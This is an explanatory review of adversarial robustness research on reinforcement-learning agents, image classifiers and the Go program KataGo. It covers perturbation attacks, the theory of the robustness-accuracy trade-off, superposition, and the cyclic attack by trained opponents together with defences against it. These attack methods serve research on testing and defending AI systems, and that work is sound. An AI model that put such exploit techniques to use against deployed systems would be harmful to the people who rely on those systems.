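Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that robustness need not lower ordinary performance at all. Let Q*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of s as the permitted observations that share its best action:

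B*(s) = {s′ in B(s) : argmaxₐ Q*(s′,a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s,a)}

Here argmax means the action, or set of tied actions, with the highest value. In Pong, for instance, a faint change to the pixels leaves the ball and paddles where they were, so the best move does not change.

Li and colleagues prove that if the adversary can only show observations in B*(s), the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, from every state. This policy picks a best action for the true state whichever permitted observation it sees, so the attack doesn't lower its return. No other policy has a higher return without an attack, and the strongest attack can't raise a policy's return, because the adversary can always show the true state.

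This is consistent with the three-state example, where the adversary shows states that call for different actions. The disagreement is about how often that happens in real tasks.

### How rare are the exceptions?

Li and colleagues prove that every exceptional state, where B(s) and B*(s) differ, lies within a distance ε of either a state where several actions tie for best or a point where Q* jumps and the best action changes. They argue that ties hardly ever occur in complex tasks. Jumps don't occur when rewards and physics are smooth, and the jumps that occur when rewards are sparse should take up no volume. They therefore estimate that the exceptional states fill a volume of about εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. This is negligible for small ε and large d.

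The proof of that estimate, however, requires Q* to be continuous and the number of tied states to be finite, which is a severe restriction. If braking is best in one region of a connected state space and accelerating is best in another, any path between them must cross a state where the two actions tie. On a line, a single tied state can separate the regions, but separating them takes a curve in a square and a surface in a cube. In two or more dimensions, the number of ties can be finite only if the same action is best in every other state.

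The exceptional states then form a band along the boundary between regions, and the band's volume shrinks only in proportion to ε. In a unit square divided by a straight boundary parallel to one side, an ε of 0.05 puts 10% of all states in the band. A single tied point would affect only 0.8%.

A small volume of the state space can also matter a lot if the agent spends its time there. A policy that balances a pole keeps it nearly upright, where a small error in the measured angle reverses the direction of the best push. But a push in the wrong direction may do little harm when the pole is almost vertical.

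*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where errors have serious consequences. A traveller can cross a deep valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be safer in fog. Here the ordinary optimal policy differs from the robust one, and a traveller who always takes the wide bridge loses time on clear days.

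The assumption is most plausible for Atari. Moving a ball by one pixel normally changes the brightness of some pixels by far more than 1/255, so an attacker limited to that amount can't turn one genuine screen into another. It is least plausible for MuJoCo, where the actions are continuous and the best force usually changes a little with every reading. The intrinsic neighbourhood, as literally defined, may then contain only the true state. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't strictly cover the MuJoCo tasks.

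### Average error and worst error

Even if the ordinary optimal policy is robust in games like Pong, agents trained to find it are fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that minimises the average error, when robustness depends on the largest error.

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns an estimate Q of Q* and takes the action with the highest estimated value. After each step, training compares Q(s,a) with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The difference is called the Bellman error, and standard training reduces its average over the states visited.

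Q can have a low average error but large errors in narrow ranges of states. Suppose that the state is a number between 0 and 1, and that Q picks the wrong action in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide. The policy is wrong in only 1% of states, so it performs well in ordinary conditions. But every state is within 0.01 of one of these intervals, so an adversary that can perturb the state by up to 0.01 can always cause a mistake.

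Li and colleagues prove that a Q-function can be vulnerable at almost every state, however small its average error is. In their example, if the largest error is tiny instead, the vulnerable states cover a length of only about 2ε around the one point where the best action changes. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a fragile Q-function, and Li and colleagues leave the question of how training arrives at fragile networks for future work.

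Their method, CAR-DQN, measures each error at the worst observation within the budget:

max over ŝ in B(s) of |r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(ŝ,a)|

It then gives more weight to the samples with the largest errors, to a degree set by a parameter λ. At λ = 0 only the worst sample in each batch counts, and as λ grows the samples count more equally. CAR-PPO applies the same idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the action probabilities directly.

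An experiment on RoadRunner helps separate the effects of the method's two parts, the search for the worst nearby observation and the unequal weighting of samples. Under attack, an agent trained on the plain average scored 0. Adding the search but weighting all samples equally raised the score to 36,760, and the full method with λ = 1 reached 48,230, so most of the improvement came from the search. Using only the worst sample in each batch reduced the score to 24,540, so minimising only the largest error wastes data.

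### Scores with and without attacks

Li and colleagues compared their method with three others. SA is the smoothness penalty of Huan Zhang and colleagues. RADIAL calculates upper and lower limits on each action's value under attack, and penalises overlaps that could lead the agent to choose a worse action. WocaR also estimates the worst-case return and trains the policy to raise it.

Each cell below gives the score without attacks, then the score under attack. The Atari attacks change each pixel by at most 1/255. For MuJoCo, the score under attack is the lowest across six kinds of attack.

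| Task | Ordinary | SA | RADIAL | WocaR | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 1,350 / 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 46,224 / 45,990 | 43,686 / 45,636 | 49,398 / 49,456 |
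| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,711 / 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,622 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,755 / 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 5,053 / 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

The Atari results support Li and colleagues. At this budget, CAR-DQN scores almost the same with and without attacks in all four games. A weaker method can make the trade-off look larger than it is. In Freeway, robustness seemed to require giving up 3.9 points with SA, but CAR-DQN gave up only 0.7. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, the CAR agents outscored the ordinary ones even without attacks. Some of that gain may come from extra training, because all the robust agents started from an already trained agent and continued for another 4.5 million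 steps.

In MuJoCo, CAR-PPO still loses more than half its score to attacks on Hopper and almost 40% on Ant. Even without attacks, its Ant policy scores 6.5% below the ordinary one. These losses may occur because the theorem's assumption fails here or because training didn't find the best policy. CAR-PPO is also sensitive to its settings. On Walker2d, the version in the table uses a λ of 100. Changing λ to 10 lowers its lowest score under attack from 4,303 to 1,098, and changing it to 1,000 lowers that score to 1,362. Either change also reduces its score without attacks by more than a quarter.

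Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attacks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced adversaries that are reinforcement-learning agents, so they can plan for long-term damage. In Li and colleagues' tests, such an adversary reduced the ordinary Hopper agent's score to 79, while the strongest earlier attack had left it at 756. A study that used only the earlier attacks would have greatly overestimated the agent's robustness.

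### A stronger ordinary agent reveals a larger loss

The 2021 paper also alternated between training agents and training adversaries. This roughly doubles the experience needed, and researchers had used it only with methods that learn from fresh experience. Nakanishi and colleagues wanted to use soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, which can reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy. They proved that the adversary's value function is the agent's own with the sign reversed. Their method can therefore use the agent's existing estimates to find the most harmful observation, without training a separate adversary. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for alternating training with PPO.

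In their tests on HalfCheetah, ordinary SAC scored 10,985 without attacks and −51 under the worst attack. The more robust of their two versions scored 6,027 and 4,647, so its score without attacks was 45% lower. CAR-PPO, in the table above, scores less than half as much as ordinary SAC without attacks. Its robustness appears to come without a loss in score because the table compares it with ordinary PPO, which scores only 5,048.

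No robust HalfCheetah agent in either study scored above 7,500 without attacks. Like crossing the narrow bridge, the fastest way of running may depend on precise readings, or robust training may have missed a fast gait that tolerates errors. Under random errors of the same maximum size as the attacks, ordinary SAC scored 6,411 and the version that did best under attack scored 5,900. A designer who expects only random errors would do better with a third agent, which Nakanishi and colleagues trained by alternating SAC with a learned adversary. It scored 7,154 under random errors but 1,823 under the worst attack.

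The other three tasks showed little or no such loss. On Walker2d, SAC with the smoothness penalty scored 5,840 without attacks and 5,180 under the worst attack, compared with 5,866 and 337 for ordinary SAC. On Ant, one of Nakanishi and colleagues' versions scored slightly higher than ordinary SAC without attacks, and raised the score under the worst attack from −1,953 to 2,757. On Hopper, ordinary SAC was already robust, scoring 3,199 without attacks and 2,979 under the worst attack. Nakanishi and colleagues link this robustness to SAC's training objective, which rewards the policy for varying its actions.

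### Changes that robust training leaves out

All these scores are for attacks that alter each pixel or reading separately, within a small limit. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on changes that need no knowledge of the policy, such as shifting the screen by a pixel or two, rotating it by a few degrees, blurring it, and altering its brightness and contrast. Korkmaz measured the damage as a fraction of the largest possible loss in score.

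In Pong and BankHeist, agents trained with SA or RADIAL usually failed as completely as ordinary ones. In BankHeist, shifting the screen by one pixel in each direction caused damage of 1.0 for both kinds of robust agent and 0.99 for the ordinary agent. Since the whole screen moves together, the best action should stay the same, so good ordinary play is unlikely to require these failures.

When Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes, the robust agents sometimes did worse than ordinary ones. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made a robust agent's performance collapse but hardly affected an ordinary agent. This shows that training against one set of perturbations can reduce tolerance of another, as Lechner and colleagues found when adversarially trained driving networks did worse in autumn and at night. The result doesn't contradict the robust agent's guarantee,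 because even the smallest of these brightness changes is outside the budget it trained on.

The evidence is mixed for Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary training produces more robust policies than adversarial training. In BankHeist, blurring the screen made the ordinary agent's performance collapse almost completely (0.98) but barely harmed the adversarially trained SA agent (0.003).

Korkmaz argues that attacks mostly add fine detail to the image, so training against them leaves the agent exposed to broader changes such as brightness. The measurements confirm that the changes affect different levels of detail. They don't show which levels the networks rely on, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

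### Changing the room instead of the image

A robot may also start work in a room that differs from the one it trained in. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. One agent controlled both cooks. Before the game, an attacker could put onions or dishes on empty counters, or onions in an empty pot, up to a fixed number of changes. To choose the changes, the attacker recorded games in the normal kitchen and estimated which changes would make the agent's usual actions least likely.

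These changes are real, so an agent that ignores them may miss something useful, such as an onion within reach. A penalty that makes the agent act the same way in similar situations could therefore be counterproductive. Wang and Liu found that existing robust training methods may not suit this problem.

Ordinary adversarial training is also difficult here because an agent that can't make any soup in the altered kitchen earns no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu therefore begin by training the agent to imitate its own earlier behaviour in altered kitchens. They make the target probabilities less extreme so the agent can still learn to respond to the changes. They then continue reinforcement learning in a mixture of normal and altered kitchens.

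This training greatly improved the agents' scores in altered kitchens and also raised their scores in the normal one. Extra practice may explain part of the gain in the normal kitchen, but either way the original agents were below the trade-off curve.

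## Shared features inside networks as a cause of fragility

Li and colleagues left open how ordinary training arrives at policies that play perfectly and then fail when a few pixels change. Research on image classifiers offers two explanations. A network may depend on faint signals that predict well on average but are easy to reverse. Or it may store more features than it has room to keep apart, so that disturbing one feature disturbs others. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge or the position of a ball.)

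### Many weak signals

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input contains one strong signal, which equals y 95% of the time, and many weak signals. Each weak signal is y times a small number η, plus random noise with variance 1.

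Suppose there are 10,000 weak signals and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak signal matches the label only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 mostly cancels the noise, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. The strong signal is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

An adversary who can shift every signal by 2η, or 0.06, can change the average of the weak signals from about 0.03y to about −0.03y, so that it points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong signal falls from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign doesn't change.

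Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid the problem. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction δ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ × 0.95/0.05 = 19δ

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack. This limit comes from inputs on which the strong and weak signals disagree. These make up about 5% of inputs in ordinary conditions, where the weak signals are nearly always right about them, and about 95% under attack, where the strong signal is right. Because the classifier can't distinguish the two situations, each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum accuracy under attack by about 19 points.

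More training data doesn't remove the trade-off, because the theorem also applies to a classifier that knows all the probabilities exactly. But the trade-off disappears if the strong signal is always right. This may be why robust training didn't reduce performance in Pong, where the ball and paddles are plainly visible and a good player doesn't need faint signals.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier with ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while one with adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding weakly correlated pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.

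In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), a perturbation computed for an ordinary agent in the game CrazyClimber reduced the performance of an adversarially trained Pong agent by 65.9%. The paper attributes this to easily altered features that agents share across games and training methods. The result suggests that different networks are sensitive to similar changes. It doesn't show that these sensitivities help either agent play, as they would have to if they were the reason for a trade-off between performance and robustness.

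### Three features in two dimensions

The other explanation concerns how a network stores features. We can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in this space. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it stores three features, some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

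Suppose that three features have directions 120° apart, each of length 1, and that their strengths in the input are x₁, x₂ and x₃. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend in its direction. The cosine of 120° is −½, so

reading of feature 1 = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

and the other two readings follow the same pattern. The network then replaces negative readings with zero, an operation called ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. The network has recovered all three values exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each reads only ½.

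Overlap is therefore useful when features are rare and seldom occur together, but an adversary can create these unusual combinations. If it can change each strength by ε, it can raise x₁ and lower the other two, which increases the reading of feature 1 by 2ε. With separate directions, the increase would be only ε. A single change can also affect several readings. For example, lowering x₃ by ε raises the readings of features 1 and 2 by ½ε each.

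The table compares three ways to store the features, assuming that each feature is independently present in a tenth of inputs, always with a strength of 1. A network that drops feature 3 always predicts that feature's average value.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Average squared error without an attack | Largest change an attack can cause in a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 separate, feature 3 dropped | 2 | 0.09 | ε |
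| Three overlapping features | 2 | 0.0165 | 2ε |
| Three separate features | 3 | 0 | ε |

With two dimensions, the designer has to choose between accuracy and robustness, but a third dimension removes the conflict. If features are common, overlap is a poor choice even without an adversary. When each feature is present in half of inputs, the overlapping arrangement has an error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for dropping feature 3.

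Larger networks follow a similar rule. If an attack has a total length of ε and we ignore the ReLU step, the squared change it can cause in a reading, averaged over the features, is at least ε² times the number of features per dimension, however the network arranges the features. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability in their toy networks closely tracked this number and more than tripled as superposition formed. They predicted that robust networks would perform worse because these networks would have to represent fewer features. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to attacks in practice, since other theories also explain the attacks.

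### Changing one and measuring the other

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes fragility. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and a negative b suppresses small amounts of interference. A column's length is about 1 if the feature is stored and near 0 if it is dropped, so Gorton and Lewis could estimate the number of features per dimension by summing the squared weights and dividing by 20, the number of dimensions.

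One experiment varied superposition by training 30 networks on data with different feature frequencies, from features present in 10% of inputs to features present in all of them. Rarer features led to more superposition. Each network was then attacked with a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99 with the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

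This experiment changes the data as well as the superposition, so the data could explain some of the effect. The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and compared them with ordinary networks trained on equally rare features. The adversarially trained networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. Many were also more robust than expected from their number of features, which suggests that the arrangement of the features also affects robustness.

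For a realistic network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations by adding together a few directions from a large learned collection. With the number of active directions held fixed, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations of robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the improvement. But a robust classifier might discard detail, which would make its activations easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlapped.

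A strong attack also increased the average number of active directions in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Attacks that work by exciting many overlapping features would have this effect. The increase could also occur because the attacked images are unlike those on which the autoencoder trained.

Gorton and Lewis could compare ResNet18 classifiers with different robustness, but they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed as a result. They argue that if superposition is a primary cause of fragility, the trade-off is unavoidable, because superposition lets a network act like a much larger one and a robust network would have to give that up. In the table above, the trade-off is unavoidable only while the number of dimensions stays fixed.

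### Later tests and objections

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more precise prediction about a linear classifier with a narrow middle layer. They calculated the most damaging perturbation from the feature directions, which determine it, and compared it with the attacks that a search found. The cosine similarities were between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the middle layer had as many units as classes, the classes took separate directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

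They then trained vision transformers to sort images into ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two units, its geometry predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the true class and the target (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten units the correlation was only 0.16. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly constant as the width changed. Reducing overlap in the last layer therefore changed the form of the attacks without making the classifier robust. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

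The main challenge comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of total activation that belongs to direction i. If 50 directions are equally active and the rest are silent, F is 50.

Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features, F, in some experiments and raised it in others. If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, F should always fall. In the ten-class tasks it often fell, by up to 60%, but it rose in wide networks. In the two-class tasks it rose to as much as twice its original value. In a ResNet18 trained adversarially on a ten-class image set, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. The deep layers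 showed no such gain in a version a quarter as wide.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis. Their ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks push networks towards fewer features. F also counts features without measuring how harmfully they overlap. Still, the results from Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, so how much performance it has to give up may depend on its size. That would fit the experiments by Lechner and colleagues, in which a large vision transformer lost much less accuracy than a standard network.

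In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two explanations by giving Gorton and Lewis's toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, whereas ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity. The design makes this outcome likely, however, because features that an attack can easily overwhelm add little to the network's score under attack. The weak features were a thirtieth as strong as the others, and a rough calculation suggests that the attack was about five times as large as a weak feature at full strength.

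### From classifiers to policies

*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest test on trained policies. Its task has two options, S and E, and three features that the agent must store in two dimensions. Features 1 and 2 never appear together after option S, and features 2 and 3 never appear together after option E. An agent that always picks S can therefore store features 1 and 2 in the same direction without making any errors. It earns 0, but if it tries E, it confuses the two features and earns −0.5. It would earn 0.5 if it kept choosing E and rearranged its features to suit that option. But each early attempt at E goes badly, so training pushes the agent back to S.

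This also happened in neural networks trained with PPO. Of 100 agents that began with a low probability of choosing E, only four ended up choosing it more than half the time, compared with all 100 that began with a high probability. When the agents had 64 dimensions instead of two, all of them came to favour E. Overlapping features can thus keep a policy from reaching the best nominal performance its network could achieve.

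Shi, Han and colleagues also directly penalised overlap between features in agents for simulated robots. For one learning method, a mild penalty raised the return on a hopping task from 177 to 184, and a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 103. The drop would be expected if separating features uses up capacity. But the researchers caution that their gains on such public tasks don't isolate superposition as the cause, and they measured return without an adversary.

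Trained policies may not have much superposition. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) treats superposition as the reason a robot policy's activations are hard to read, and uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the features. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis even in large language models, because sparse autoencoders can find readable features even when no features overlap.

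Superposition is more plausible in policies that act on images, where most features are absent most of the time, than in policies that act on joint readings. Bereska and colleagues found no real superposition in networks trained to sort or reverse sequences, probably because the features there are active too often. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds are also rarely zero. Yet many policies that act on them are fragile too, so something other than superposition may explain much of their fragility.

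The claim that superposition makes sequential policies fragile remains a hypothesis until someone tests it directly. Researchers would need to train policies of the same size on the same task, vary only how much their features overlap, and measure their returns with and without attacks. The test would have to cover whole episodes, because errors can build up from step to step.

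## A Go program's blind spot and its trace in the network

Another way to study fragility is to start with one known failure and look for its cause inside the network. Researchers have tried this with KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, each trying to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last of them.

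KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, the program uses the network to explore likely continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so the relevant perturbation is an opponent who plays unlike KataGo.

### Losing to a weak player

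In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. The opponents could place stones or pass, like any other player. They had no access to the network's weights, but they could run the network on any board position to predict KataGo's next move. Each version of KataGo stayed fixed while the opponents trained against it, starting with early versions and moving to later ones that searched more.

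The first successful opponent exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. Its odd play led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. The patched version won 46% of its games against the original, so the rule weakened it only slightly. They then trained a new opponent against the patched version, and it learned to exploit a weakness that is much harder to remove.

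This opponent builds a small group that looks certain to die, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the opponent surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
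| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The opponent plays at a novice level and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

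In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game, it could have saved the ring as late as move 189. The researchers thought even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move.

More search helps, because KataGo can then look far enough ahead to find the capture. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had played a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But opponents trained against a KataGo that searches more learn to set traps that take more moves to play out. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

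### Counting around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation based on how its convolutional network processes the board. In each layer, a point receives information only from the points next to it, so information crosses the board step by step. For example, if the network has counted three liberties to the east of a stone, and the stone has one of its own, the next layer can pass a total of four to the stone's western neighbour.

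This method works if the group branches without joining itself. In a ring, however, the count can go all the way round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has five liberties, a count that goes round twice reaches ten, and the group looks much safer than it is. To avoid the error, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, which takes more capacity. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play does little to train the network to use the better method.

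Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. His main evidence was that the misjudgement usually disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. He also found that other Go programs, including ELF and Leela Zero, badly misjudge rings.

Wang and colleagues note that hand-written code already supplies KataGo's network with liberty counts. The error may therefore affect a broader estimate of whether a group is safe. Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, described the faulty method as counting eyes as well as liberties. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two eyes is normally safe from capture.

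### Two boards that differ by one stone

Wang and colleagues compared nearly identical boards to find where the misjudgement arises. In one pair, based on a real game, changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring. This changes the score by at most one point and affects neither the best next move nor which groups can survive. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

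The researchers ran both boards through the network without search and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Each main layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one value for every point on the board. At layer 25, the activations for the two boards were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board, most clearly the ones the researchers labelled M4 and K15.

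They then gave the board with the intact ring to two versions of the network, one from before KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions and one from after. The same channels stood out, and adversarial training had changed their activations in much the same way as breaking the ring had.

Other pairs of boards gave more evidence of the link with rings. In a position the researchers built by hand, the same channels differed most between the two boards. When the ring was in no danger of capture, the difference was fainter but still visible. When the ring was already broken on both boards, moving a stone had no unusual effect on M4 or K15, so the channels don't respond this way to every change.

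These results identify channels to test, but they don't show that the channels cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels but don't report doing so. A causal test would run the network on the intact ring, replace the values in M4 and K15 with those from the broken ring, and check whether the network now predicts the right winner. For comparison, researchers would make the same replacement in other channels.

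The channels might instead carry the result of an error made in an earlier layer. Breaking the ring changes the network's estimate of who will win, so any channel that carries this estimate should change too, perhaps over the whole board. Wang and colleagues also found that adversarial training noticeably changed the activations from about layer 16, and especially from layers 21 and 22. They caution that the channels at layer 26 may not be the source of the problem.

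The comparison also doesn't show what the network computes. Wu's explanation predicts that counts grow as they travel round the ring, but a difference between two sets of activations isn't enough to establish whether they do.

If researchers found a change to these channels that corrected the misjudgement, they could run ordinary games with the altered network to see whether it plays any worse.

### Three defences and the opponents that beat them

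In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new opponents against each.

**Training on attack positions.** In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 400 games against the new network when KataGo used search. But after Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

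Tseng and colleagues trained two new opponents against KataGo's December 2023 network. One used another form of the cyclic attack. The other exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic opponent's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift opponent won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which builds larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

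The researchers also alternated between training KataGo and training an opponent for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. The final KataGo network beat all the earlier opponents when it used a moderate amount of search, but when it searched with 4,096 visits, it lost most games to an opponent trained specifically against it.

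Another opponent, which had never played against the intermediate networks, won 81% of games against the final network at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the training offered some protection. Both opponents still relied on rings. People find the variants of this attack equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network apparently had to learn to defend against each one separately. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

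For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch. A transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board within one layer, so it doesn't need to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. With 65,536 visits, the new program was about as strong as the best human professionals. An opponent adapted from the original attack beat it in 78% of games.

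The table shows how the cyclic opponents did against each defence. The last column compares the computing power used to train each opponent with that used for the network it attacked.

| Network attacked | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | 97% | not reported | 10% |
| Attack positions, May 2023 | 47% | not reported | 13% |
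| Attack positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% | 467% |

The higher win rates against later networks don't show that training on attack positions made KataGo worse, because the opponents differed in their starting points and training. The transformer's opponent took a relatively large amount of computing power, mainly because it was adapted from an earlier attack that had taken a lot to train. The adaptation itself took less computing power than training the transformer.

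The transformer result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution. Wu had said before the test that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. The transformer also misjudged a ring on a board of only 11 by 11, giving white a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits in a position that black should win. When the researchers broke the ring by swapping one stone, its estimate for white fell to 1.7%.

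The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, though the transformer might have learned a similar way of counting. Wu's other point, that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn to handle them, applies to both kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program that faces only copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

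### The cost in ordinary playing strength

Nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues estimate the loss at 107 Elo points when both versions use 4,096 visits. In direct matches, the undefended network won 66% of games against the defended one, which was still far stronger than any person.

Some of this loss may be avoidable, because the researchers simplified the experiment by using a single set of rules and switching off several features of KataGo's usual self-play. In preliminary tests, ordinary play often became much weaker when 20% or more of the training data came from the attack. At 10%, the network quickly learned to resist the attack without an obvious loss of strength, so the researchers chose roughly that proportion.

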